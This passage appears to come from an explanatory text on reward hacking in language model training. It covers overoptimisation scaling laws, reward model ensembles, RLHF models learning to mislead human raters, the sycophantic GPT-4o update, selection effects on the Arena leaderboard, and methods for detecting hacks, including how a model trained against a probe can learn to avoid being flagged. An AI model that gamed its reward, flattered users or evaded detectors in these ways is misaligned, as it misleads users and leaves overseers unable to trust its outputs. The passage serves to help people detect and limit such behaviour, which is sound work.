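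2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels.
4. They optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked what the gold model thought of the results.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues calculate how far this moves the output from the starting model with a formula that later work treats as an upper bound:

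KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They write d for the square root of this value, and found that the true score, measured from the starting model's average, follows

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The table shows the result with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
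| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early, and with these values few developers would sample enough answers to lose it. If b were 0.5, the gain would peak at about six answers and disappear entirely at 147.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is much better evidence than a good fit to data they already had.

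For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (a − b × log d). The true score falls more gradually after its peak, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further for the same improvement, so a KL distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. In these experiments, the KL penalty in the usual training objective worked like stopping the training earlier. It didn't improve the true score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

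Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, so our developer's 3,000 labels would leave only a small margin above that threshold.

### Why noise is not enough to explain the fall

Random error in the reward model would make the measured score too optimistic, but it wouldn't normally make the true score fall. Suppose an answer's measured score is its true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then

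expected true score = measured score × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and one that scores 4 is worth 2. The developer gets only half the value the score indicates, but choosing higher-scoring answers still improves the output.

Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, so the cause must have been either systematic errors or a kind of noise with occasional huge values. Careless raters can't explain this because the gold model always applied the same standard. The experiment therefore isolates the reward model's own errors and shows that perfectly consistent labels don't prevent them. But it can't show how people's weaknesses add to the problem, since flattery wouldn't raise the gold model's scores unless that model shared the human weakness for it.

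*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It took win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL distance but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Because the true score again comes from a model, the result supports the shape of the curve more than any particular stopping point.

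### Five reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should make the mistakes harder to exploit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with human preference labels. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five versions of a base model five times each. The five versions differed only in the random seed used for pretraining.

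All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Accuracy on held-out labels is therefore a poor predictor of how a reward model will behave once a language model is optimised against it.

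Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well they fit the preference labels. This constant can differ between models, so the median or lowest score across several models can be meaningless. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the scores for each pair of responses towards a sum of zero.

They then used groups of five reward models to choose the best summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary output. Single reward models averaged 85.3%, groups that shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and groups with separate pretraining reached 90%. In reinforcement learning, the groups with separate pretraining also had the fewest cases in which the reward rose while a larger reward model's score fell.

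That larger reward model was trained on the same preference labels as the smaller ones, so it may have shared their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those labels.

Averaging the scores of five reward models did not prevent some hacks, because all five rewarded them. In the preference data for a chatbot, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After the chatbot was trained against the five models, about half its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

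Judge models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics problems, using language models' assessments of its solutions as the reward. Several evaluators gave a smoother signal than one, and accuracy improved at first. With more training, the evaluators' reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

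### When raters approve of wrong answers

Raters can also share a weakness. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks with known right answers, which were answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each output. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passage questions and 18.3 on the programs.

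Reward hacking can look like progress. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong both before and after training, and raters approve 80% of the right ones each time. If they approve 40% of the wrong answers before training and 64% after, the overall approval rate rises from 60% to 72%, although the model is no more accurate.

Adding raters would then make the problem worse, because Condorcet's jury theorem implies that majorities become less accurate as they grow when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If three independent raters each have a 40% chance of approving a wrong answer, the majority approves it 35% of the time. If each has a 64% chance, the majority approves it 70% of the time, and with five raters this rises to 75%.

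Other researchers reviewed the study's code and reported on LessWrong that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They found no evidence for the effect in the one experiment they corrected. The risk is plausible even if the original numbers are wrong, because the example above only needs raters who miss some errors and a training process that favours those errors. It is much less certain how quickly ordinary training produces convincing wrong answers.

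### GPT-4o and sincere approval

The most prominent case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

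Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points above it on an extra signal, thumbs ratings. If thumbs make up 20% of the reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the honest answer is 0.4 points ahead. If thumbs make up 40%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and training will favour it whenever the same choice comes up.

Before the launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve launches measured flattery. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update.

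The A/B tests were poor protection because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures are close to the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so the same bias could raise both that signal and the test results. A larger test would have given more precise results with the same bias.

The methods for dealing with bad raters wouldn't have helped either, because these users weren't colluding or clicking carelessly. Bridging could reward flattery, since people on both sides of a political divide may enjoy it. If OpenAI had pooled the testers' labels with the users' and estimated reliability from agreement, the testers who had doubts would probably have been scored as unreliable.

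The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, OpenAI began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

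OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. The account is much stronger evidence that good results with users can coincide with a serious failure, since OpenAI saw both within a few days.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Developers can optimise against human votes without further training by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Even if the variants are equally good, their scores differ by chance, and the highest is likely to be too high. For 27 equally good variants with independent errors, the best score is about two standard errors too high on average.

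On Arena's scale, a rating based on 1,000 votes against well-measured opponents of equal strength has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would therefore appear about 22 points better than it is. That is equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, which could matter near the top of a close ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and the researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. They also submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

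Before this experiment, they had simulated how much private testing would raise the best score. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Either would be far more than luck would produce with a few thousand votes.

Arena rejected these figures. It pointed out that the two Aya scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was sampling noise. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the reply, says the simulation drew the variants' scores from a bell curve, and that the width the researchers chose for the curve determined the result. Arena's own simulation used identical submissions and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The calculation above would give about 14.

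Arena is right about how much luck adds to the winner's score, but Singh and colleagues were also describing variants that really differ. If a developer tests 27 different models, part of the winner's lead will last because visitors do prefer that model. Arena considers this part harmless because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that a developer who tests many models privately can overtake a developer whose models are better on average but who submits only one.

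Whether that is reward hacking depends on why visitors prefer the winner. The selection has worked if they prefer it because it is more accurate, but if they prefer it because it is longer or more flattering, the developer has optimised for flaws in their judgement, much as best-of-n sampling optimises for flaws in a reward model.

Llama 4 shows that the customised and ordinary versions of a model can perform very differently. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta entered in LMArena was customised for human preference, and Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the ordinary version did significantly worse when it joined the ranking.

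Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model, so the result doesn't show a gain on the live ranking. That objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that models can learn to do better on Arena-style tests without improving much elsewhere.

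Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena. Arena sells evaluation services to companies it ranks, and LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with.

### What Arena changed

Arena responded mainly by collecting new votes after a model's release. Arena says that since 18 September 2025 it has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. This works well for correcting scores that are too high by luck. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 private votes, adding 3,000 fresh votes reduces the average error to 5.5 points, and dropping the private votes eliminates it.

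Fresh votes don't remove an advantage that comes from appealing to visitors' weaknesses, because new visitors are likely to have the same ones.

Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still privately test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but it has adopted neither proposal.

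Arena has also changed how it selects models for battles and how it lists models before release. Its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) gave higher-scoring models a greater chance of appearing in a battle. Under the April 2026 version, public models typically have equal chances, with exceptions such as new and leading models. This partly answers the complaint that large companies' models appeared more often and so gave their owners more data. Arena also lets developers list a model shortly before its public release, but they must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses the kind of confusion that Llama 4 caused.

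### Detecting a hack

No single test covers all three causes of reward hacking, so a developer needs to know what each test can miss.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels on current outputs | A continuing budget for ordinary raters | Anything that fools or pleases those raters |
| Expert audit | Experts with time, sources and a written standard | Rare faults, and faults the standard doesn't mention |
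| Disagreement among reward models | Several models, preferably with separate pretraining | Errors that they all share |
| Counts of simple features | A list of features, such as length or formatting | Hacks that leave no mark on the surface |
| Questions with known answers | Tasks that a program or trusted key can check | Failures on open-ended tasks |
| Internal representations | Access to the model, and usually labelled examples of hacking | Hacks unlike those examples |

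Fresh labels are the most direct test of the reward model. At regular points during training, our developer could have raters compare the current model's answers with the starting model's on 400 prompts. If the reward model predicts a 73% win rate and raters choose the new answer only 58% of the time, the reward model overestimates the improvement. The margin of error is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the 15-point gap. The developer should stop training when the raters' win rate stops rising, even if the reward continues to climb. This won't identify the best moment exactly, because the true score changes slowly near its peak, but for the same reason, stopping slightly early or late makes little difference to the true score.

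For an audit, the developer could give experts 100 randomly chosen answers and enough time to check every claim and source. A fault that affects 3% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, but one that affects 1% has only a 63% chance. The developer could add some of the highest-scoring answers, where hacks are most likely, as long as it excludes them from the estimated failure rate.

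Experts can also reveal whether ordinary raters are being fooled. The developer collects 100 answers from an early version of the model and 100 from a later version, all of which experts have found to be wrong. If raters approve 40 of the early answers and 60 of the later ones, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005). This test works even when the model's overall approval rate looks good.

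Measuring disagreement among reward models requires no new human labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of the same outputs agreed less as training went on, especially when the models had different pretraining. A developer could track this and send the answers the models disagree on to human raters. But agreement is weak evidence of safety, because reward models can all make the same errors on outputs that are very different from their training data.

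Counting features is crude, but it would have caught the hack that the five reward models missed. In a sample of 200 answers from the trained chatbot, the developer would have expected about 16 lists based on the preference data and found about 100. The developer would still have to decide whether the extra lists are a problem, since users may find some of them useful.

Internal representations are the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. They might show that the model treats a false claim differently from a true one, even when its answer is convincing. Wang and colleagues divide detection work into monitoring during training, checks during use and audits afterwards. They include methods that examine internal structure as well as outputs.

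Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. It could detect errors in models that researchers had trained to deceive, but it did not work on models that had become misleading through ordinary training. If a model has no internal sign that an answer is wrong, perhaps because it has learned a persuasive style, such a probe may have nothing to detect.

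A detector can also become less useful if the developer trains the model to pass it. If the developer penalises every answer that a probe flags, the probe's output becomes part of the reward, and the model may learn to avoid the flag without becoming more honest. The developer should therefore keep some tests out of both training and the choice between variants.
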